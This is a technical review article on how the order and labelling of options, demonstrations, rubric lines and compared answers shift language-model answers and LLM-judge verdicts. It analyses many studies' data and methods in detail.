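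Without letters, Zheng and colleagues found only marginal bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 13B and Vicuna 7B, but still pronounced bias in Llama 30B, Vicuna 33B and Falcon 40B. Letters therefore don't fully explain the bias in Llama 30B, the model with the 27-point gap between A and D. *GYROval* quotes another case from the same experiments, Falcon 7B Instruct, whose RStd fell from 28.7 to 13.7. For Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the bias on MMLU and ARC. The researchers suggest that letter and position preferences had partly offset each other, a possibility that the scrambling test does not rule out.

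Alzahrani and colleagues also repeated the scrambling test, moving each option together with its letter. The change in RStd varied so widely across models that they called the test inconclusive about position. They then replaced the letters with either $, &, # and @ or a set of rare characters with no natural order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter. Accuracy fell for every model and most models became more biased, so obscure labels are not necessarily neutral.

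A test with the rare characters shuffled either the symbols alone or the option texts alone. The bias changed unpredictably in both cases, and the test did not show how much each cause contributed. Some of that unpredictability may be noise, because the test covered only three MMLU subjects, about 300 questions in all. Each recall depends on about 75 questions and has a standard error of 5 or 6 points. The test is too weak to confirm or refute the claim that letters dominate.

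### Replacing the letters with codes

A more direct test of position uses labels that don't reveal the order. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model, as a judge that picks the best of three or four images generated for a prompt. The judge saw the images for each of 300 prompts in three different orders. With the labels A to D, it picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even spread.

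Seo then replaced the letters with two-character codes unrelated to the order. The judge picked the first image in 51.8% of calls, and its choice changed with the order of the images on 62.7% of prompts, compared with 59.7% when the labels were letters. A preference for the letter A cannot explain these results. Writing a full ranking might also have drawn the judge towards the first image, so in another test Seo stopped asking for one. The judge still picked the first image in 44.8% of calls.

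This experiment avoids the main weakness of the removal test because the judge answers with a label in both conditions. However, it covers only one small model choosing among images, and the result may not carry over to text. Renaming the assistants strongly affected one text judge, Claude-v1.

For text, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used 400 questions from a Ukrainian exam for prospective judges. The researchers showed only the four options, without the question, and labelled them with Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or numbers. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first and last options.

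| Labels | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 9.2% | 41.5% |
| Cyrillic letters | 9.8% | 47.7% |
| Numbers | 9.0% | 31.0% |

A preference for particular letters should change when the letters change. The avoidance of the first option hardly changed, but the preference for the last one varied by almost 17 points. The paper concludes that the bias on these questions is "positional first and token-dependent second".

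That conclusion is slightly too strong, because all three sets of labels kept their natural order. The last option always had the last symbol in its series, so a preference for symbols late in a series would produce the same pattern. Hiding the question also lets bias affect the answer more than usual, since the model has less information to use. With the questions visible, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about three quarters of them correctly.

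Some experiments remove the labels but control for the resulting change in scoring. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on 191 questions in three set-ups. It scored letters with letters present, option texts with letters present, and option texts without letters. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the printed letters. The version without letters did best on all three measures, but the model's answers still depended on the order of the options. In one example, reordering the options changed its answer from Mickey Mouse to Bugs Bunny both with and without letters.

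Option letters can even reduce a position preference. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examines where models put the correct answer when they write multiple-choice questions. When the prompt asked for options without letters, the models put the correct answer first more often. Writing a question is a different task from answering one, but the result fits the possible cancellation in Llama 2.

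Both effects can be small. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of whether models give in to users, separately tested the effects of which verdict each letter stood for and which verdict came first. The letters made no difference, and being listed first gave a verdict an advantage of 2.1 percentage points on average. In about 83% of cases, a model gave the same answer to an item in all 33 runs. GPT-5 mini was one exception, with order effects of up to 23 points in a yes-or-no format.

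### What each cause can explain

These experiments are evidence that some models prefer certain labels and some prefer certain positions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's recalls still differed by letter after scrambling had spread the letters over the positions, and Qwen3-VL-4B still favoured the first image when the labels were meaningless codes. The experiments do not show that label bias outweighs position bias in language models in general. That claim holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo if the removal test is sound, but it is doubtful for Llama 30B, and the evidence from Qwen3-VL-4B points the other way.

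We cannot assign each preference a percentage of the total bias, because the two may oppose each other. In that case, removing one can increase the bias, as may have happened with Llama 2. The strength of each preference also depends on whether the model answers with a letter or with text.

Some order sensitivity comes from neither a position preference nor a label preference. Seo also ran Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger version of the same judge, which picked the first image in 27.3% of calls, close to an even share. Its choice still changed across orders on 43% of prompts. A fixed preference for the first position, or for the letter A that always labelled it, cannot explain those changes. The effect of order may depend on the particular images or on which ones are adjacent.

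*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives the exact relation between such changes and an overall bias score. Suppose each option appears in every position equally often. A question whose answer never changes then adds the same number of picks to every position, so only questions with changing answers can tilt the totals:

spread over positions = flip rate × spread among the questions that flip

The flip rate here is the share of questions whose answer changes in at least one of the orders. In a hypothetical four-option test, 20% of questions flip, and the answers to those questions land on the first position 55% of the time and on each of the others 15%. In a second test, 40% of questions flip, with 40% of their answers on the first position and 20% on each of the others. Both tests have an overall spread of 3.5 points, although order changes the answer to twice as many questions in the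 second. A score near zero after removing the letters, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's RStd of 1.0, therefore does not prove that the answers no longer depend on order.

Label and position effects can be separated without changing the way the model answers. For four options W, X, Y and Z, four layouts are enough:

| Layout | First place | Second place | Third place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: W | B: X | C: Y | D: Z |
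| 2 | C: X | D: W | A: Z | B: Y |
| 3 | D: Y | C: Z | B: W | A: X |
| 4 | B: Z | A: Y | D: X | C: W |

Every option appears once in each place and once with each letter, and every letter appears once in each place. If the effects of place and letter are additive, averaging over many questions by place gives the position preference, and averaging by letter gives the label preference. However, scrambled letters are unusual and may make the model less accurate, as results from GPT-3.5 Turbo suggest. Using codes without a natural order would reduce that problem.

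Cancelling the bias does not require separating position preference from label preference. *PageRecall* moved the option texts between fixed letters and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy on its development questions from 85.4% to 90.2%, though only two answers changed. PriDe, the correction that Zheng and colleagues propose, also estimates the two preferences together.

Rotation can mislead when every question uses the same list of options, because position is then also tied to content. Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, gives the example of sorting satellite images into ten types of land, with "annual crop" always first and "pasture" always sixth. A 4-billion-parameter model chose pasture for 3.1% of the images, although the true share was 6.7%. Averaging over rotated lists improved accuracy on pasture from 30% to 51% but lowered it on annual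 crops from 55% to 36%. The model's preference for early positions had been raising its accuracy on the categories listed there.

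## Classification: the order of categories, scores and examples

A prompt for grading film reviews might list five grades from "1: very negative" to "5: very positive", show 25 reviews with their correct grades as demonstrations, and end with the review to be graded. An experimenter can reorder the list of grades or the demonstrations, or move all the demonstrations after the review. None of these changes gives the model new information about the review.

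### Early work on examples and categories

Research on demonstration order began with GPT-3. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with four film reviews as demonstrations, in every possible order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. Much of this variation came from recency bias, as the model tended to repeat the label of the last demonstration. When three positive reviews came before one negative review, it classified nearly 90% of the test reviews as negative. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that good orders did not carry over between models. With one order, the largest GPT-2 model reached 88.7% accuracy and the next largest reached 51.6%.

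Demonstration order still matters in newer models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in *Order Matters* and found that accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.0 points when they reordered the demonstrations and 2.3 points when they replaced them with different ones. For GPT-5 Nano, reordering had the larger effect. A standard deviation of 2 points, which looks small next to GPT-3's range, can mean that many individual answers changed. If reordering moved 20% of the 500 test items between right and wrong at random, the standard deviation would be only about 1.4 points.

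Wang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT*, ran GPT-3.5 Turbo twice on each text and shuffled the list of categories before each run. The predicted category changed for 87.9% of the texts in TACRED, a hard task with 42 possible relations between two names in a sentence, and for 35.7% of customer queries to a bank. The model favoured categories near the top of the list, and asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference. The study did not measure how often predictions change when the order stays the same. It included a conventional trained classifier whose predictions never changed, but that classifier does not read a list of categories, so shuffling could not have affected it.

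### Ten models and three tests

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* They had ten models grade 200 film-review sentences from the SST-5 dataset. They tested label order by reversing the scale so that 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative, changing the demonstrations to match, and converting the answers back before comparing them. They tested demonstration order by using the original order, a random one, and two sorted by grade, ascending and descending. They tested placement by putting the demonstrations before the sentence to be graded, after it, or half on each side.

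The table gives the flip rates in percent. The last two columns come from a second experiment with random decoding, which compared the variation between repeated runs with the effect of reversing the scale.

| Model | Label order | Demonstration order | Placement | Repeat noise, random decoding | Label order, random decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 24.0 | 22.5 | 5.0 | 16.5 |
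| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 32.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 13.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 33.0 | 39.4 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5 | 30.0 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 30.5 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
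| Grok 4.3 | 9.5 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

The first three columns are not directly comparable. The label-order test compares two prompts, while the other tests compare three or four and count a sentence as flipped if any answer differs, so a sentence has more chances to be counted as flipped in those tests.

Wang and colleagues call the bias universal because all 30 confidence intervals in the greedy experiment exclude zero. This is weak evidence because this type of interval excludes zero if even one sentence flips. They also treat greedy decoding as free of noise, but Ayyagari found in reruns that commercial models can change their verdicts even at temperature 0.

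The comparison with repeat noise is more convincing. For the first six models in the table, reversing the scale changed significantly more answers than rerunning the same prompt, by 5 to 12.5 percentage points. For the other four, the difference could be due to chance. Those four also wrote the most hidden reasoning, between 156 and 512 tokens for a one-digit answer. The researchers argue that noise merely obscures the bias in these models, but the same noise may have inflated their results under greedy decoding. Qwen3.7-Plus, for example, changed 15.5% of its answers when the scale was reversed and 13.5% when the same prompt was rerun. The study gives no noise figures for demonstration order or placement.

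The largest number in the table, 61.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, needs caution for a different reason. Putting the 25 completed examples last lowered that model's accuracy by 26 points. That version of the prompt starts with the sentence to be graded and an empty label, and it ends without a request for the missing label. The model may simply have failed to identify which sentence it had to grade.

The placement of demonstrations can matter even without that confusion. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, tested ten open models with five demonstrations each. One comparison moved the demonstrations from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt, the general instructions that precede that message, so they came before the question in both positions. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the move changed over 20% of the 3-billion-parameter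 Llama 3's answers and under 10% of the 70-billion-parameter version's. Early placement was best on average, though the best position varied with the model and the task.

When one prompt contains many texts to process, the texts can also be reordered. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports gaps of at least 40 points between each model's best and worst arrangement. Its arrangements deliberately put texts with different labels in set places, so a random order would probably hurt performance less.

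### What raises and lowers the flip rate

Wang and colleagues then varied the prompt and the model one feature at a time. They started with the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-8B and averaged its results over five datasets with two, three or five categories. The first row of the table gives its accuracy and flip rates in percent, and the other rows give changes from that baseline in percentage points. For demonstration order, each column compares a random order with one grouped by grade.

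| Set-up | Accuracy | Label order | Grades rising | Grades falling | Demonstrations after | Demonstrations split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.6 | 12.7 | 30.8 | 26.1 | 54.0 | 48.6 |
| Three categories | +25.0 | −16.3 | −32.4 | −26.4 | −17.2 | −25.3 |
| Two categories | +43.9 | −17.3 | −47.4 | −35.6 | −33.1 | −48.9 |
| Words as labels | +1.3 | +59.5 | −13.2 | −2.0 | +19.5 | +4.4 |
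| "Option_1" to "Option_5" | +6.5 | +0.5 | −7.3 | −7.3 | −10.9 | −13.0 |
| No list of categories | −3.7 | +48.8 | −11.9 | +8.4 | −13.5 | −12.2 |
| Base model | +7.2 | −0.7 | −3.4 | +12.5 | +20.1 | +26.2 |
| Reasoning version | +3.1 | +9.4 | −8.8 | −2.1 | −21.0 | −18.3 |

Using fewer categories was the only change to the prompt that consistently improved both accuracy and stability. The reductions can exceed the rates in the first row because this test used only the two five-category datasets. Some of the gain would appear even if the model's judgement were no better. Once "positive" and "very positive" are merged, switching between them no longer counts as flipping, and the two-category version also drops every neutral text. The accuracy expected from random guessing also rises from 20% with five categories to 50% with two.

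The stability ranking of the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3-8B depended on what was changed. The base model was about as stable as the instruction-tuned one when the scale was reversed, but much less stable when the demonstrations were moved, which changed roughly three quarters of its answers. The reasoning version was the most stable when placement changed and the least stable when the scale was reversed. These results are averages over very different datasets for one small model family, so they don't establish a general effect of either kind of training.

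Small changes to the prompt's wording and formatting also raised the flip rate. Phrasing the instruction as a question rather than a command raised it by 20.5 points in the comparison with falling grades, and replacing the colon after "Label" with a tab raised it by 15.6 points.

Studies differ on whether using fewer demonstrations reduces order sensitivity. When Wang and colleagues showed one example per category instead of five, the demonstration-order flip rates fell by 16.8 and 7.3 points. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotions, reports the opposite for two-category tasks, where accuracy varied less across orders as the number of examples grew. The arrangement of the examples may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues grouped them by grade, so a larger set made longer blocks with the same label, whereas *Seeing the Unseen* shuffled them at random. *Seeing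 the Unseen* also found that grouping examples by label reduced accuracy when there were 32 or more, which supports this explanation.

### What reversing the scale measures

Reversing the scale in the label-order test both moves "very negative" from the top of the list to the bottom and changes its number from 1 to 5. A model might therefore change its answer because it is biased towards a position in the list, is biased towards a particular number, or has learned that a 5 usually means something good.

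Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, applied the same kind of reversal to seven judges that score texts, but they interpret the changes as reliance on the usual meaning of the numbers. They also subtract the share of scores that change on an identical rerun. On summaries, Gemma 4 31B changed 19% of its scores after a reversal and 2% on a rerun, an excess of 17 points. GPT-5.4 changed 18% after a reversal and 14% on a rerun, an excess of 4 points. Across five benchmarks, the excess was above 2 points in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The scale clearly affects the scores, but the reversal alone cannot show whether position or meaning is responsible.

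The ablations by Wang and colleagues help to settle this. One version of the prompt has no list of categories, only the instruction "Classify the sentiment" followed by the demonstrations. Reversing the scale in this version changes only the numbers on the demonstrations, yet the flip rate rises to about 60%, so the order of a list can't be the cause. The most likely explanation is that the model keeps giving high numbers to positive texts despite what the demonstrations show.

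The jump of 59.5 points for word labels can't come from confusion over numbers, but it may come from an error in the study rather than from order sensitivity. Another of the study's prompts used word labels without a list of categories. If its demonstrations had kept their correct words, the ordinary and reversed prompts would have been identical, and greedy decoding on the researchers' own machine should have produced almost no flips. Instead, the four models tested flipped on 82% to 84% of texts. Either the reversed demonstrations labelled positive texts "negative" and negative texts "positive", or the step that converts answers back turned identical answers into opposites.

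Either possibility would produce a rate close to the observed one. A model that sensibly called a text "positive" both times would count as having flipped, and only "neutral" answers would count as stable. If answers were spread evenly over the categories, the flip rate would be 100% for two categories, 67% for three and 80% for five, which averages 85% over the five datasets. The result for word labels is therefore poor evidence about the effect of order.

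Small models struggle to learn labels whose meanings have been swapped. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave demonstrations with swapped label meanings to eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. None learned to classify correctly under the swapped meanings.

The same problem affects the study's tests of corrections. PriDe and Contextual Calibration, the method from *Calibrate Before Use*, both estimate a model's fixed preference for each label and adjust for it. Label-order flips rose by 0.7 points with PriDe and 3.3 points with Contextual Calibration. This would be expected if most flips come from the habit of giving good texts high numbers, because that habit depends on the text, not on a fixed preference for any label. These results do not show that the methods would fail against a true preference for a position.

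Averaging the answers from both scale directions, or from two orders of the demonstrations, lowered accuracy by about a point or less. Averaging leaves one final answer, so the study reports no flip rate for it. Having the model compare each text with every demonstration lowered accuracy by 8.9 points and raised label-order flips by 27.8, but the reversed version also changed the question from which text was more positive to which was more negative. Asking the model to insert the text into a sorted list lowered accuracy by 27.6 points.

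Only one procedure reduced flips with little loss of accuracy. The model saw one example from each category and chose the closest, repeated this with five sets of examples, and took a majority vote. Flips fell by 18.1 points and accuracy by 0.7. Voting probably explains some of the improvement, since the ordinary method used a single answer in each direction.

Prompts tuned on one model also transferred poorly to others. The prompt chosen to minimise label-order flips in Qwen3-8B lowered that model's flip rate from 12.7% to 11.7% but raised Gemma 3 12B's from 9.8% to 14.6%.

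### Scoring one text against a rubric

To test position more cleanly, an experimenter can keep each number attached to its description and change only the order of the lines. This works well with rubrics, where scoring a text means choosing one of the listed descriptions. A typical rubric describes a poor answer beside "Score 1", an excellent one beside "Score 5", and the levels in between. Reordering these lines doesn't change what any score means.

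Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the scores from 5 down to 1 instead of from 1 up to 5. On a benchmark of 2,780 answers, this changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's. The study has no identical reruns to show how much of this is noise. A rough substitute is its version that keeps the usual order but replaces the digits with Roman numerals, which changed 16.5% and 33.0% of the scores. Reversing the order therefore changed more scores than this other cosmetic edit, by about 7 and 13 percentage points. GPT-4o's scores correlated slightly better with human scores when the list was descending, so the usual order is not necessarily more accurate.

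Reversing the list of scores once can't show which positions a judge favours, because most of the texts may deserve the same score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* solves this by using ten orders, which start the lists 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 from each score in turn and wrap around. Every score then appears twice in each position, so a judge that gave each text the same score in every order would choose each position 20% of the time.

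The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the first and last lines on the two datasets with human ratings.

| Judge | Stories, first | Stories, last | Summaries, first | Summaries, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.4 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.2 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 23.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17.4 | 24.3 | 18.4 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.3 | 24.9 | 21.6 | 24.3 |
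| Gemma 3 27B | 13.9 | 29.3 | 11.5 | 31.4 |

The direction of the bias depends on the judge. With the same prompts and texts, GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first line and Gemma 3 27B favoured the last. Both judges showed the same biases on the two remaining datasets, which contain chatbot answers. Each score kept its own description, so the judges' usual interpretation of a 5 cannot explain the pattern.

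The number of score levels also mattered. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and stronger with two or nine. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, and writing the rubric as prose strengthened the position preference by 21%. Adding two worked reference points, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%.

Averaging scores over the ten orders improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 cases, mainly for strongly biased judges. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement that ten gave, while running the usual order ten times gave 8%.

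The order affected even GPT-OSS-120B, which had almost no overall preference for a position. Averaging over the ten orders changed its top choice among four candidates on 21% to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because averages can separate candidates that received the same whole-number score in the usual order.

The prompts that ask for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, don't list score descriptions, so the order of those descriptions can't affect the scores. When the researchers rotated the criteria, position still affected the score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge, dataset and criterion. The largest shift in a criterion's average score was 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Qwen3.5-9B rated how engaging a story was about half a point above its own average when that criterion came first, and a quarter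 of a point below when it came fourth. The judge writes its scores in the order listed, so earlier scores may influence later ones, though the experiment did not test this.

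## Comparing two answers: how much the verdict depends on order

Two answers can appear in only two orders, so a single swap covers every arrangement. Shi and colleagues ran this swap test with 15 judges on two benchmarks. Including seven more open models in an appendix, the study covers over 150,000 evaluations.

On MT-Bench, each judge compared answers from 30 models with Vicuna 13B's answers to the same 80 questions, or 2,400 pairs. On DevBench, a software development benchmark, each judge compared designs by ten models with human designs, or 1,120 pairs. Judges were prompted to give reasons as well as a verdict.

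The table gives position consistency and net primacy, which is positive when verdicts lean towards the first answer and negative when they lean towards the second.

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench net primacy | DevBench consistency | DevBench net primacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.76 | −0.22 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.70 | −0.22 | 0.69 | −0.29 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.59 | −0.32 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
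| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | −0.18 | 0.23 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | −0.23 | 0.84 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.57 | −0.30 | 0.66 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.67 | −0.07 | invalid | invalid |
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.83 | +0.13 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.79 | −0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | +0.12 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.76 | +0.02 |
| o1-mini | 0.76 | +0.04 | 0.84 | +0.07 |
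| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.89 | +0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.77 | −0.10 | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | +0.03 | 0.47 | −0.25 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash returned no usable verdict in 96% of its DevBench runs. Llama 3.1 8B failed in 25% of its MT-Bench runs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 13% of its DevBench runs, so their figures are less reliable than the others.

Consistency runs from 0.57 to 0.82 on MT-Bench and from 0.23 to 0.89 on DevBench. It is unclear how far these figures are above guessing, because the paper contradicts itself about which benchmark allowed ties. It is DevBench in the main text and MT-Bench in the appendix.

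Random variation between identical runs explains only part of the inconsistency. GPT-4's repetition stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench implies that two identical runs disagreed at most 6% of the time, compared with 18% after swapping the order of the answers. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures are 22% and 43%.

Some judges' inconsistent verdicts split almost evenly between the two positions, while others' nearly all favour the same one. Out of 100 MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first in both orders for about 8, and whichever came second for about 10. Out of 100 DevBench pairs, Claude 3 Haiku chose the second answer in both orders for about 76, and the first for about one. All four Claude models leaned towards the second answer on DevBench, whereas Claude-v1 had strongly favoured the first in the original MT-Bench experiment.

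### The same judge on different tasks

A judge's consistency and its preference for the first or second answer can both change substantially between benchmarks. Llama 4 Scout's consistency was only 0.12 on DevBench but 0.79 on MT-Bench. Gemma 3n E4B leaned slightly towards the first answer on MT-Bench (+0.07) and strongly towards the second on DevBench (−0.40). Shi and colleagues give GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of a judge whose preference switches from one position to the other, but its DevBench figure of +0.02 is too small to distinguish from zero.

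The two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, the fixed models they compare others against and whether they allow ties, so the task may not be the only cause of these changes. Comparisons within MT-Bench mostly avoid this problem. GPT-4o was more consistent than GPT-4 on MT-Bench's coding questions but less consistent on its other kinds of questions.

Shi and colleagues also gave four judges lists of three answers from MT-Bench. Requiring the same winner in all three orders is a stricter test than a single swap, so consistency should be somewhat lower than for pairs. If a judge picked its original winner in each of the two extra orders as often as it does after a swap, and the two results were independent, its consistency would be the square of its consistency for pairs.

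| Judge | Pairs | Square of pairs | Lists of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than this yardstick, and 12% of its outputs were unusable. For the other three models, the stricter test could explain the whole drop. The comparison is rough because the lists and the pairs contained different mixes of answers.

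### What predicts consistency

To find out which factors matter, Shi and colleagues used stepwise regression, which adds or removes one variable at a time. It keeps a change if that lowers the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood of the data under the model. The table shows how much the AIC rises when each variable is removed from the final model, so larger numbers mean the variable adds more. A dash means the procedure had already dropped the variable.

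| Variable removed | Consistency, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Direction, MT-Bench | Direction, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 718 | 1,794 | 1,237 | 1,645 |
| Quality gap | 753 | 415 | 48 | 55 |
| Task | 68 | – | 220 | 16 |
| Model being judged | 30 | 35 | – | 6 |
| Length of answers | 1 | 7 | – | 0 |

The judge matters most in three of the four columns and about as much as the quality gap in the other. The paper calls this factor "familial", but the regression treats judges individually instead of grouping them by company. Verdicts do vary by model family, however. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on over 70% of MT-Bench comparisons, while GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from them on around 40%.

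Length adds almost nothing to the regression. But the regression used average lengths, so it did not test whether order matters more when one answer is much longer than the other.

The result for the quality gap is partly due to how the study measures it. The gap is the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, and every inconsistent pair counts as a tie, or half a win. Suppose a model wins 60 out of 100 pairs in both orders and the other 40 are inconsistent. Its win rate is 80%, so the gap is 30 points, the largest possible at a consistency of 0.60. If the judge contradicted itself on every pair, the measured gap would be zero, however different the answers were. Low consistency therefore forces the measured gap to be small, so the regression cannot show how much the difference in quality itself affects consistency.

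### Newer judges

*BayesJudge* repeated the swap test with three judges on pairs of news summaries from the SummEval dataset. The judges ran at temperature 0 and returned a single letter, with C for a tie. The main sample had 1,000 pairs. The table shows the number of pairs on which the verdict depended on order. Its last column converts the estimated bias β into the chance of picking the first of two equally good summaries, leaving out ties.

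| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | First slot twice | Second slot twice | Other changes | β | Chance of picking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 | −0.11 | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 | −0.57 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 | −2.35 | 1% |

All three judges were given the same summaries and prompt, so the differences must come from the judges themselves. The task also matters. In Ayyagari's comparisons, where one model was clearly stronger, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the same model in both orders.

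*BayesJudge* describes DeepSeek V4 Flash as effectively unaffected by position, because the plausible range for its β includes zero. But the raw counts, 68 against 38, suggest a small lean towards the second summary. McNemar's test on these counts gives 7.9, well above the threshold of 3.84, although many pairs share a source article and so are not fully independent.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* seems to show the opposite preference in GPT-4o-mini. Over 50 trials per question, the answer labelled A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions, compared with 17 for GPT-4.1-mini. A split as uneven as 21 to 8 would happen only about 2% of the time if GPT-4o-mini had no preference. With so few questions, however, the difference between the two judges could be due to chance.

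This result may not measure position bias. The paper treats A as the answer shown first, but it also says that the order was random in every trial and that answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini. For half of the questions, at least 96% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts agreed. If A meant the first slot, the judge would have picked the same slot almost every time on those questions, whichever answer was there. More likely, A meant a particular answer, and the judge consistently preferred one of the two texts. The 21 wins would then show GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own answers, a possibility the paper raises as a limitation. *BayesJudge* is much better evidence about this judge's position bias.

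### What the judge has to return

Shi and colleagues asked the judge for reasons, while *BayesJudge* asked for one letter, so the output format may explain some of the differences between their results. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested several formats on the same 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer is known to be better. The judge either scored both answers from 1 to 9 or named the better one, with or without a short explanation first.

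The researchers calculated a judgement for each order from the probabilities of the possible verdicts, then measured the gap between the two judgements. The table shows the average gap and the average squared gap, which gives more weight to large gaps.

| Judge and format | Gap, reasons first | Gap, no reasons | Squared gap, reasons first | Squared gap, no reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, two scores | 0.090 | 0.076 | 0.057 | 0.031 |
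| GPT-4o, names a winner | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two scores | 0.199 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names a winner | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, winner or tie | 0.683 | 0.518 | 0.547 | 0.340 |

When GPT-4o named a winner, writing reasons first left the average gap the same but more than doubled the average squared gap. With reasons, the two averages were nearly equal (0.086 and 0.083), as they would be if every gap were either zero or a complete reversal. Changing the order therefore left most verdicts unchanged and completely reversed a few. Without reasons, it shifted the probabilities by smaller amounts on more pairs.

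Asking for two scores roughly halved the average gap for Llama 3.1 8B. The number of changed winners may not have halved, because two scores can swap places while moving by only a point or so.

Averaging a judge's probabilities across both orders, instead of comparing its two verdicts, helps most when the judge is inconsistent. Suppose a judge gives answer X a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The two verdicts would contradict each other and count as a tie, but the average probability is 65%, so X wins. When Llama 3.1 8B gave reasons and could call ties, averaging before picking the most likely verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%. For GPT-4o, which was more consistent, accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%.

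A judge can also score each answer in a separate prompt, so there is no order to vary, but the scores may not separate close answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the average scores of the two answers differed by 0.19 points out of 10 with one judge and 0.36 with the other, while a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

### Telling the judge to ignore order

The comparison prompts in the judgment-distribution paper told the judge to avoid position biases, so the gaps in the table remained despite that instruction. Such an instruction can also increase the bias. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey describes tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, in which models repeatedly chose between two options under different labels and system prompts. Across eight models, the option labelled "Response B" won about 61% of the time. When the labels were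 (A) and (B), an instruction to "avoid any position biases" increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels.

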